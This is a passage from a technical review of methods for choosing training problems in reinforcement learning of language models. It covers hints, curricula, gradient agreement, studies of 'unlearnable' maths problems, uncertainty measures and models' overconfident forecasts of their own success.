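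The same partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles. Partial scores rose a little, but the share of complete solutions stayed at zero. The model had started with no successes on either family, so developers could not have used the pass rate to decide which one to pursue. A short training run would not have helped them decide either, because a developer who gave up 300 steps after the return to the stricter reward would have rejected both.

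### Hints that get shorter

Qu and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They selected 256 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and added the opening of a human-written solution to each. They usually chose the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. The model then trained on equal numbers of prompts with and without these hints, but was never trained to reproduce the hints. The table shows its results on the same problems without hints.

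| Training | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| GRPO on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO on the hard problems, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems and hints | 14.0% | 36.4% |

GRPO made progress even without hints, so some of the pass rates must have been slightly above zero. Because the model had trained on these problems, some of the improvement could be memorisation. But hints also helped on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest outside the training set. The model's single-attempt success rate there was 37.8% after training with hints and 31.0% after GRPO on the hard problems alone.

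Zhu and Han (2026) measured how much help a model needs on such problems in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*. A 1.7-billion-parameter model failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on all 2,000, it still failed more than three quarters of the 147 in eight new attempts. Zhu and Han then gave the original model part or all of a stronger model's solution. Within eight attempts, it solved 2.2% of the problems with no hint, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution, 53.6% with half, and 85.4% with all of it.

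Zhu and Han gradually withdrew the hints during training. At first, a hint could be any length up to the full solution. When the model succeeded in at least half its attempts with a shorter hint, that length became the new maximum for the problem. Later failures did not raise it. They trained the model on 128 of the problems. Its average score on nine tests, taken without hints, rose from 36.8% to 47.3%, compared with 44.3% after GRPO training on all 2,000 problems.

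One of the nine tests consisted of 22 held-out problems that the original model had also failed in all 64 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy on these rose from 0.6% to 31.8%. With a threshold of 20 points, such problems are a problem spot, although 22 is a small sample. Selecting by *p*(1 − *p*) would have excluded all of them. Ordinary GRPO on the 2,000 problems reached 23.9% on the same test, so the model could learn much of what it needed from easier problems.

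Hints can also help distinguish the competition problem from the hash. If a hint contains all but three bits of the secret string, the tutor can guess the rest one time in eight. Leaving out another bit halves that chance, and practice can't improve it, so the hint can never become much shorter. On a problem that the tutor can learn, the hint it needs should shrink as training continues.

### Easier problems of the right kind

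Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, changed only the training data. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. When the star had ten branches of ten points each, the model's success rate stayed at zero under ordinary reinforcement learning and under three methods designed for rare rewards.

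Ordinary reinforcement learning worked when half the training examples were smaller stars, with five branches of five points. The model reached about 85% accuracy on the large stars, compared with about 65% when it trained on the smaller stars alone.

Other easy examples did not help. On stars with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. On stars whose branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither habit works on a large star. Training on a mix of all four kinds of star succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including examples of every available difficulty when developers don't know which one is right.

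That advice conflicts with Qu and colleagues' results, where adding 1,000 easy problems cut success on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. The results probably differ because small and large stars require the same procedure, while two mathematics problems may have almost nothing in common. When Qu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one of the same difficulty.

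Sun and colleagues saw a similar difference when they replaced partial credit with practice on other Manufactoria puzzles. Practice at recognising patterns on the tape led to almost complete success on the original puzzles, while practice at reading the tape as a number, which was about equally difficult, did not help. Searching for practice problems by pass rate alone would therefore not favour either kind.

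### The leap year and the coin toss

Among the eight test cases, the coin toss has the highest *p*(1 − *p*) score, 0.25. The ribbon question scores 0.24, and the other six score zero, including the leap-year question, where a short lesson would fix the failure.

Suppose the tutor gives 28, the right answer to the leap-year question, a probability of one in a million. With groups of eight rollouts, GRPO would see a right answer about once in 125,000 groups. Training directly on the right answer doesn't have to wait for a lucky rollout. If 28 is the only answer that earns a reward, the average reward is *p*, and by the chain rule

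∇*p* = *p* × ∇ ln *p*

Reinforcement learning follows ∇*p* on average, while training on the right answer follows ∇ ln *p*. At this pass rate, the gradient for reinforcement learning is a million times smaller. A few worked examples about century years can therefore correct a mistake that reinforcement learning would almost never correct. Worked examples seem better suited to teaching a missing fact than to teaching a long argument, since imitating full solutions to hard mathematics problems did much worse than reinforcement learning with hints in both studies.

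Foster and colleagues mention the coin toss as a weakness of their score. If a fresh toss decides the result of each attempt, the tutor's reward doesn't depend on its answer. The parameter updates then average out to zero, and the score stays at 0.25 however long training runs. A finder rewarded with this score could return the same coin toss forever. If the answer key instead records one past toss that came up heads, GRPO will teach the tutor to answer "heads" to that question. Its pass rate on the question will rise to 1, but it will still be right about only half of new tosses.

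Multiple-choice questions have a milder form of the problem. A tutor that guesses at random among four options has a pass rate of 0.25 and a score of 0.19, three quarters of the maximum. In both cases, developers can detect guessing by checking whether the pass rate on held-out neighbours stays at chance during training.

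## What gradients reveal about whether a failure can be fixed

A pass rate measures how often the actor succeeds at a task, but not whether practice on that task would help with similar ones. Gradients provide some evidence about this. The gradient of the loss on an example determines how training on it would change every parameter, so developers can compare the changes two examples would produce without training on either. Each gradient takes about as much compute as one training step, far less than even a brief training run.

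### The effect of one training step

Write *g*(*x*) for the gradient of the actor's loss on example *x*. A training step on *x* changes the parameters from θ to θ − η*g*(*x*). If the step is small, the loss on another example *x*′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

L(*x*′; θ − η*g*(*x*)) ≈ L(*x*′; θ) − η *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′)

The dot product *g*(*x*) · *g*(*x*′) multiplies the two gradients' entries for each parameter and adds up the results. A training step on *x* lowers the loss on *x*′ by about the learning rate η times this dot product. The error in this estimate is proportional to η², so halving η cuts the error to about a quarter. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, compared the estimate with the actual change in loss on 100 pictures of handwritten digits and found a correlation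 of 0.978 over individual training steps.

If *x*′ is *x* itself, the loss falls by η‖*g*(*x*)‖², where ‖*g*(*x*)‖ is the length of the gradient. This amount is positive whenever the gradient is non-zero, so a small enough step on such an example lowers its loss. That holds whether the example's answer is correct or misprinted, so a long gradient shows only that training can fit the example.

The dot product for two different examples can be positive, zero or negative. Suppose a model has two parameters and the learning rate is 0.01. The gradients below are invented.

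| Train on | Gradient | Test on | Gradient | Dot product | Change in loss, trained example | Change in loss, tested example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon question | (3, 1) | Rope question | (3, −1) | 8 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| One serial number | (6, 0) | Another serial number | (0, 6) | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| February 1900 | (3, 1) | February 2024 | (−2, 1) | −5 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The serial number has the largest gradient, and training on it lowers its own loss fastest but doesn't help with the other serial number. Most of what the model learns from the ribbon example carries over to the rope example. In the last row, training on 1900 makes the model worse at 2024, and the third clause of the definition rules out this kind of harm.

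Long gradients produce large dot products, so researchers often divide the dot product by both lengths to get the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Here the cosines are 0.8, 0 and −0.71. Fort, Nowak and colleagues used both the cosine and the sign of the dot product to study how well networks generalise in *Stiffness* (2019). On a dataset with 100 classes of images, gradients agreed most between images of the same class, and more than usual between images of related classes.

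### What a set of examples has in common

Training normally averages the gradients of many examples. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) splits each example's gradient into a part shared with other examples and a part specific to that example. Averaging keeps the shared part at full strength but divides each specific part by the number of examples. Training therefore changes the model most in ways that help several examples at once.

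Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with four training examples. Each has one feature of its own and one that all four share. In the average gradient, the shared feature has four times the weight of any unshared one, so training also improves the prediction for a fifth example that has the shared feature. Without the shared feature, the model can still fit the four examples, but only by memorising each one.

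They measure agreement by comparing the average gradient with the individual ones:

α = ‖average of the gradients‖² / average of ‖gradient‖²

For *m* examples, *m*α is roughly the number of examples that a step on one example helps, counting that example. It equals 1 if the gradients are all at right angles to each other and *m* if they are identical. In the four-example case it is 2.5, because a step on one example helps that example fully and each of the other three half as much.

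The researchers then trained one image network on real photographs and another on pictures of random noise. Both fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only the one trained on photographs did well on new pictures. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, each one helped about 40 others at the peak. With random noise, the figure usually stayed below 5.

A different network gave reason for caution, because the figure reached 40 even with random noise. The agreement was in the later layers, while in the first layer each picture helped only itself. Chatterjee and Zielinski call an average over the whole network a "blunt instrument". Developers who use this average should repeat the measurement with shuffled answers, as they would after a brief training run.

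Low agreement can also mislead, because it may reflect how long the model has trained rather than anything about the inputs. Fort and colleagues found that agreement fell towards zero once a network began to overfit, even between pictures of the same class.

### Scores based on gradient length

Older methods used only the length of the gradient. Many come from active learning, where developers choose which inputs to pay people to label. Because the label isn't known yet, *expected gradient length* averages over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

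EGL(*x*) = Σ_y p(*y* | *x*) ‖∇L(*x*, *y*)‖

If a model gives "heads" a probability *p* on a question with two possible answers, the length of the last layer's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p* when the answer is heads and to *p* when it is tails. The expected length is then proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.5, so the coin toss gets the highest possible score, as it did when developers ranked tasks by reward variance. Measuring whether gradients agree avoids this error, because the gradients for heads and tails point in opposite directions and cancel out over many tosses if the model gives each answer 50%.

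BADGE, the method in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), treats the model's best guess as the label and computes the gradient for the last layer only. It then picks a batch of inputs whose gradients are long and point in different directions. A long gradient guarantees that training will change the parameters, but not that the change will improve the model. The variety in direction keeps developers from paying to label many inputs that would teach the model the same thing. This variety is useful for choosing between sets, but the gradients within a problem spot should point in similar directions.

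GraNd, short for gradient norm, is the length of an example's gradient averaged over several training runs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) used it in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* to decide which training pictures to discard. They showed that removing an example from a training step can't change the progress on any other example by more than a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. This justifies discarding examples with short gradients, but it doesn't show that examples with long gradients are useful, because, as Paul and colleagues note, long gradients may cancel out.

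The original paper reported that GraNd worked even in untrained networks. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not repeat this. In untrained networks, GraNd mostly measured the size of an image's pixel values, and selecting images by it was no better than selecting them at random. Kirsch traced the original result to a software bug. When the researchers asked for the network saved at step 0, the program treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest saved network, so the "untrained" scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper.

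Scores from a few passes into training do work. Using a closely related score, based on the size of the prediction error, Paul and colleagues discarded half of the CIFAR-10 pictures and slightly improved accuracy. But the highest-scoring pictures became less useful as the share of wrong labels increased. Garima and colleagues used this link between high scores and wrong labels to find mislabelled pictures. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then ranked them all by how much training on each one lowered its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures. A finder that rewarded long gradients would therefore tend to pick out wrong labels.

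### Hard problems that stayed unlearned

In 2026, two research groups disagreed about whether gradients can identify tasks that a language model can't learn. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They excluded problems that the model never solved during training, because GRPO gets no gradient when every rollout fails. The remaining problems had some correct rollouts, so a developer choosing tasks by success rate would have kept them.

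A problem counted as *learnable* if the model improved on it during training, and as *unlearnable* if the final model still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts. Chen and colleagues trained each model three times and kept only the problems that fell into the same group every time. The table gives each group's share of the hard problems.

| Model | No correct rollout in at least one run | Learnable | Unlearnable |
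|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

A shortage of correct rollouts does not seem to explain why the unlearnable problems failed to improve. The researchers sampled four times as many rollouts and gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect rollouts in each update, reusing earlier correct ones where necessary. Still, only the learnable problems improved. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts per group, made little difference, and neither did loosening the limits that GRPO normally places on each update.

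Training the smallest model directly on correct solutions from a larger one raised its pass rate on the learnable problems but hardly changed it on the others. For each unlearnable problem, GPT-5 then wrote five similar problems and a series of simpler steps leading to the answer. The model learned the simpler steps easily, but this barely helped it solve the original problems. Training on the easy and learnable problems first did not help either.

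Chen and colleagues then compared gradients. For 100 problems from each group, they sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. The unlearnable problems' gradients had much lower cosines with those of other problems, including other unlearnable ones. One problem is to find the positive integer *x* for which *x*(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) + 1 = 379². Some of GPT-5's variants of this problem change only the letter and the number on the right. A person who could solve one could solve them all, but the reported cosine was only 0.30. Problems that look alike to people can therefore require quite different changes to a model.

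Poor reasoning in some correct rollouts may explain this. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct rollouts from 0 to 5, and those for unlearnable problems scored lower. In one problem, a babysitter earns $1 for the first hour, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, after which the cycle repeats, and the task is to find the total for 39 hours. Six full cycles and three more hours come to $132. In one badly reasoned rollout, the model added up the first eight hours to get 22, added 11 twice for no valid reason to get 44, then multiplied by 3. This also gives 132, so the rollout earned the full reward. Training on it would reinforce mistakes that cancel out on this problem but on almost no others.

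Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. *Mid-training*, which is further training on selected text before reinforcement learning, looked more promising. Two versions of a Llama model trained on another 20 billion tokens had higher gradient similarity on hard problems than the original. But they measured only the similarity, so they did not show that the problems had become learnable. Even if mid-training works, 20 billion tokens may be far beyond a developer's budget for fixing one set of failures.

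### The same problems, measured again

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five training runs. They used 1,023 problems, including 156 that Chen and colleagues had called unlearnable. Over 100 training steps, the pass rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points on those 156, 11.0 on the learnable problems and 36.7 on the easy ones. The researchers found larger gains on the 156, of 12 to 13 points, when they tested the model before and after 120 steps with 256 attempts per problem. These were training problems, so some of the improvement could be memorisation. The set would not have met a 20-point threshold for a problem spot after this much training, but "unlearnable" is too strong a word for it.

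The list of unlearnable problems was also unstable. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that the model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. Chen and colleagues' rule excludes a problem if even one training run never produces a correct answer to it. Applying this rule to the five new runs left 74 problems. Excluding a problem only if none of the five runs produced a correct answer left 228. Lists based on a single run contained between 145 and 150 problems, so the size of the list depended far more on the rule than on which run was used.

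Requiring the same label in every run changes which problems are selected. A problem counts as hard in one evaluation if the model solves it three times or fewer in 32 attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 8% will meet that threshold about 75% of the time, but it will meet it in all five evaluations only 24% of the time. As developers add runs, the remaining problems are increasingly those with a pass rate near zero. The other part of the rule then removes many of these because the model never solved them. Of the 218 problems removed this way in the new experiment, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

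Much of the instability came from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 problems that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from two different training runs scored 0.75 on average. Two lists from the same trained model scored 0.80, so about four fifths of the disagreement appeared without any difference in training.

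The number of attempts needed for a reliable list can be worked out in advance. If *K* is the number of successes in *N* attempts, a problem with a true pass rate *p* counts as hard with probability

q_N(*p*) = P(*K* ≤ 0.1 × *N*)

One success in eight attempts is a pass rate above 10%, so a problem counts as hard only if all eight attempts fail. A problem with a true pass rate of exactly 10% has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of failing all eight, so two evaluations of the same model will label it differently about half the time. Chakma and colleagues estimated the distribution of true pass rates across their 1,023 problems and calculated how much two lists of hard problems should be expected to agree.

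| Attempts per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the range of the data. The researchers recorded their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before running those evaluations, and the results were slightly better than predicted (0.85 and 0.87). The numbers will differ for other models and collections because they depend on how many problems have pass rates near the threshold. For a fixed total number of attempts, pooling them all also works better than splitting them. One evaluation with 128 attempts gave an agreement of 0.88, while requiring a problem to count as hard in four separate evaluations of 32 gave 0.79.

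An unreliable list of supposedly hopeless problems may do little harm if developers only use it to choose training data. Chakma and colleagues trained models after excluding the problems on either a short list, which removed 5% of the useful training signal, or a long list, which removed 28%. Accuracy on new problems differed by less than a point. Reporting that a particular problem is hopeless requires much better evidence.

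### Unequal samples and gradient similarity

Chakma and colleagues also found a flaw in the gradient comparison. With 200 rollouts per problem, the easy problems had a median of 65 correct rollouts, while the unlearnable ones had 8. An average over 8 gradients is much noisier than an average over 65, and noise lowers the cosine.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that every problem has exactly the same true gradient, with a squared length of 1, and that each rollout adds random noise with an average squared length of 16. After averaging *n* rollouts, the expected cosine between two problems is about

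1 / (1 + 16/*n*)

This gives 0.33 for 8 rollouts and 0.80 for 64. Problems with many correct rollouts would look 2.4 times as similar to each other as problems with few, even though their true gradients were identical.

In the actual data, the easy problems' gradients were 2.33 times as similar to each other as the unlearnable problems' were. With 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88). The table shows the average cosine within each group.

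| Correct rollouts per problem | Unlearnable | Learnable | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.139 |
| All available | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.329 |

A finder has to distinguish learnable hard problems from unlearnable ones, but with equal samples their gradient cosines are nearly the same. On this evidence, gradient similarity would be a poor way to decide which hard problems to train on. Most of the attention has gone to comparing easy problems with unlearnable ones, which is rarely useful for a finder because pass rates already separate those two groups.

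That conclusion is tentative. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems in the gradient experiment had enough correct rollouts for the comparison with 11, and those were probably the easier ones. Chen and colleagues also compared each problem with the whole training set, whereas the table gives cosines within groups. They sampled five times as many rollouts, which would have reduced the noise but not the imbalance between groups.

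The finding of slow improvement still holds in the second study. Chakma and colleagues tested two simple explanations for it and rejected both. The unlearnable problems did contribute to fewer updates, because all eight rollouts in a group often failed. But 35 of the 156 contributed to at least as many as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. GRPO's division by the spread of the scores did not explain the slow improvement either, because it made the unlearnable problems' updates slightly larger than those for easy problems.

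The most plausible remaining explanation is that many of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. Chakma and colleagues could not test this because they had not saved the text of the rollouts. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes a method that tries to correct for bad reasoning by giving a correct rollout a larger reward if its gradient points in the same direction as a reference solution's. The babysitting rollout would probably earn less than one that counted the cycles properly. However, the method needs a worked solution for every problem.

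Both studies used small models and only mathematics. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, and Chakma and colleagues trained only the one with half a billion. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, compared with 5,120 in the original experiment. Neither study can show whether a larger model would have fewer unlearnable problems. It may reach fewer right answers by luck, in which case more of its hard problems would be learnable, or it may have just as many unlearnable problems at a higher level of difficulty.

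### Beyond a single step

The dot product predicts the effect of one small step from the actor's current parameters. Every step changes the parameters and therefore the gradients, so training on one example may help with another later in training even if it wouldn't now.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how far off the prediction can be. Suppose a task needs two skills, and the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2. If both parameters start at 0, the gradient is exactly zero, so the method predicts that training can't help, even though the loss would be zero if both equaled 1. If both start at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step lowers the loss by only about 0.002, from 0.49. At that rate, training would take about 250 steps. But improving either skill speeds up learning of the other, and after 31 steps the loss has fallen by about 97%. The puzzle-solving model that made almost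 no visible progress for 450 steps and then improved suddenly may have been in a similar position.

Garima and colleagues extend the calculation by adding up the dot products at several saved stages of a training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected stages may make the estimate less accurate. The underlying theory also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. The larger difficulty for a finder is that the later stages don't exist until somebody has trained the model, and by then the developers can measure the improvement directly.

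### The serial number and the wrong answer key

Gradient agreement gives the right result for serial numbers as long as the set includes many different calculators. Each number has a large gradient, but most of it is specific to that number. Some agreement will remain because all the answers have the same format, and the control with shuffled answers should reveal this. If the finder submits a hundred wordings of one pupil's question, the gradients will agree strongly. The result therefore depends on the choice of set, as it does in a brief training run.

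The wrong answer key is a harder test, because the developers compute the gradient from the key. The tutor is confident that 15% of 240 is 36, so a key that lists 34 produces a large gradient. This gradient probably points in a different direction from those of other percentage questions, and a finder that required agreement among gradients would reject the question. But the developers wouldn't know why the gradient was isolated. Chen and colleagues' outliers had correct answers, so an isolated gradient may come from a misprint or from a sound question that the model represents badly.

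If an answer key makes the same mistake on many questions, such as adding successive discounts together, each question calls for much the same change to the model. The gradients then reinforce one another, and their agreement makes the error look worth learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect in a small model that had to multiply single-digit numbers. For each of 64 questions, the automatic check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

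Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that the check accepted. When the check accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training cut their share to 2.5%, because it penalised that answer on the other 63. When the check accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. One of the ten runs ended at 56%, which raised the average considerably, and five ended below 13%. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. When each question had its own parameters, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference, so the effect came from the gradients the questions shared.

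Unlike the misprinted key, this check never rejected a right answer, so a consistently wrong key could do more damage than the experiment suggests. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the check that removed the same number of errors, and true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. Developers who can't review a whole answer key should start with wrong answers that the key accepts on many questions and that the actor already tends to give.

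## Uncertainty as a sign of what can be learned

A gradient-based test can give the wrong result if the answer key is wrong, because the gradient depends on the key's answer. Developers can measure the actor's uncertainty without a key, from the probabilities it gives to different answers or from how much its answers vary. It seems reasonable that a model has most to learn where it is least sure, and Christiano listed explicit signs of uncertainty among the ways to recognise a problem spot.

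But a model can be unsure of something that nobody could teach it. Suppose the tutor gives "heads" a probability of 50% on the next toss of a fair coin. It also gives "yes" 50% when a pupil asks whether 1 is a prime number, because its training never settled the point. If *p* is the probability of one of two answers, the uncertainty in bits is the *entropy*

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

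Both questions have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. One lesson would teach the model that 1 isn't prime, but no lesson would help it with the coin. A finder rewarded for entropy would get the same reward for both questions.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the outcome itself and causes irreducible error. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more data should remove it. The boundary depends on what the model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. The tutor sees only the question, so its uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric.

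### Measuring disagreement

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a score that is meant to pick out the epistemic part. They considered every setting of the parameters θ that might be right given the training data D, each with its own probability. Learning the answer *y* to a question *x* makes some settings more likely and others less. The expected fall in uncertainty about θ is

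H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, *x*, *y*]

where E_y is an average over the possible answers. Using this formula directly would mean updating the probabilities of all the settings for every candidate question and every possible answer. But the formula gives the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters, which is symmetric. The answer carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the answer, so the same quantity equals

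BALD(*x*) = H[*y* | *x*, D] − E_θ H[*y* | *x*, θ]

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The table shows the score for two equally likely models.

| Probabilities of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
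| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.999 and 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits | 0 bits |

The original formula gives the same result for the second row. Before the answer is known, the two models are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. A "yes" makes the first model 90% likely and a "no" makes the second 90% likely, so either answer reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. In the first row, either answer leaves the two models equally likely, so the label carries no information about which is right. This is why data can be expected to help only when the uncertainty is epistemic. Houlsby and colleagues note that a learner that uses the first term alone can keep requesting labels for the noisiest inputs.

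Nobody can average over every setting of a large network's parameters, so researchers train an *ensemble* (a few copies with different random starting points) and apply the formula to the copies' predictions. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) used the BALD score to choose which galaxies people should label next.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty, as BALD does, can have only a small benefit over simpler methods. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), a classifier reached 61.9% accuracy with randomly chosen examples and 62.8% with BALD. Choosing the examples on which the classifier was least confident, without separating the two kinds, gave 63.4%. BADGE, which uses gradients to choose varied examples, gave 64.6%.

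### Sampled answers and semantic entropy

Training several copies of a large language model is rarely practical, so developers usually sample several answers from one model and measure how much they differ. Different wordings of the same answer would inflate this measure. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before calculating entropy.

Suppose the tutor answers the ribbon question ten times, giving "8" twice, "eight pieces" twice and "0.08" six times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. Semantic entropy counts "8" and "eight pieces" as the same answer, which gives 0.97 bits.

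All these answers come from one setting of the parameters. In the BALD formula, variation within a single model belongs to the second term, which the formula subtracts. Semantic entropy therefore can't separate the ribbon question from the coin toss, which scores about 1 bit. The hash and the serial number score even higher, reaching the ten-sample maximum of 3.3 bits if the tutor makes up a different string or number each time. The leap-year question scores zero because the tutor always answers 29.

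A question with several right answers also looks like a gap in knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that *N* equally good answers produce an uncertainty of log *N*. A tutor asked to name a prime below 20 could choose any of eight, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty even though every choice is correct. The same paper found that models often pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it confidently, so ambiguity can also lower the uncertainty score.

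Clarifying a question and asking it again can help show where the uncertainty comes from. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested this by sampling ten answers before and after a clarification. Uncertainty fell most on questions that the paper's own method had classed as ambiguous, and least on those where it had attributed the uncertainty to a gap in the model's knowledge. This check keeps ambiguous questions from being mistaken for problem spots, but wording the hash question more clearly would leave the tutor just as uncertain.

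### Asking the model whether it will succeed

A developer can also ask the actor for the probability that it will solve a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for this probability on 1,140 short programming tasks before the models attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models did improve from one version to the next.

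Experiencing failure helped the models only partly. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and charged $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model would fail half of them. After eight contracts, every model still forecast success more than half the time on average, although some had learned to decline more contracts.

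Two studies tested longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and asked each model to judge solutions produced by an agent built on the same model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for a forecast before the model started a task from TBLite, a set of 100 jobs that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

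| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% |

Broken tests can't explain all of the gap on SWE-bench Pro. The higher of OpenAI's two estimates for the public set is that 34% of tasks are broken. If the same share of the sampled tasks were broken and the agents failed all of those, their success rates on the sound tasks would be about 53%, 33% and 41%, still far below the forecasts.

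A finder can correct forecasts of success that are always 30 points too high, as long as they rank the tasks correctly. Kaddour and colleagues measured this ranking as the chance that a task the agent solved had received a higher forecast than one it failed, so guessing would score 50%. Forecasts made before the work began scored 62%, 53% and 64% for the three models. Forecasts made after seeing the solution scored slightly lower, at 58%, 51% and 55%, perhaps because a plausible program raises the forecast even when it is wrong. Both sets of scores are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

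Asking the models to look for bugs before forecasting made them less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it didn't get better at ranking good solutions above bad ones. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for bad solutions, but this difference could have been due to chance.

Success is especially hard to forecast for agents that switch approaches. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that web research agents did so in 87% of attempts, and that their confidence predicted the outcome better after the last switch than before it. By then the agent has done much of the work, so the forecast can save little of it.

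*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, a model's ratings of its ability and of the effort a task needs predicted success better than its stated confidence. But a problem spot is a set of inputs, and *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their skill at a whole task were fairly unreliable, while their answers to individual items were more informative.

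Even a perfect forecast of success would not be enough for the finder to identify which failures training could fix. A tutor could correctly predict that it had no chance on either the hash or the competition problem, and the developers would still not know which one to train on.

### Does the two-way split hold up?

Several recent papers argue that uncertainty can't be cleanly divided into epistemic and aleatoric parts. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on language-model agents, shows that the definitions in use contradict each other. Suppose only two models remain possible, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but almost at its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain possible.

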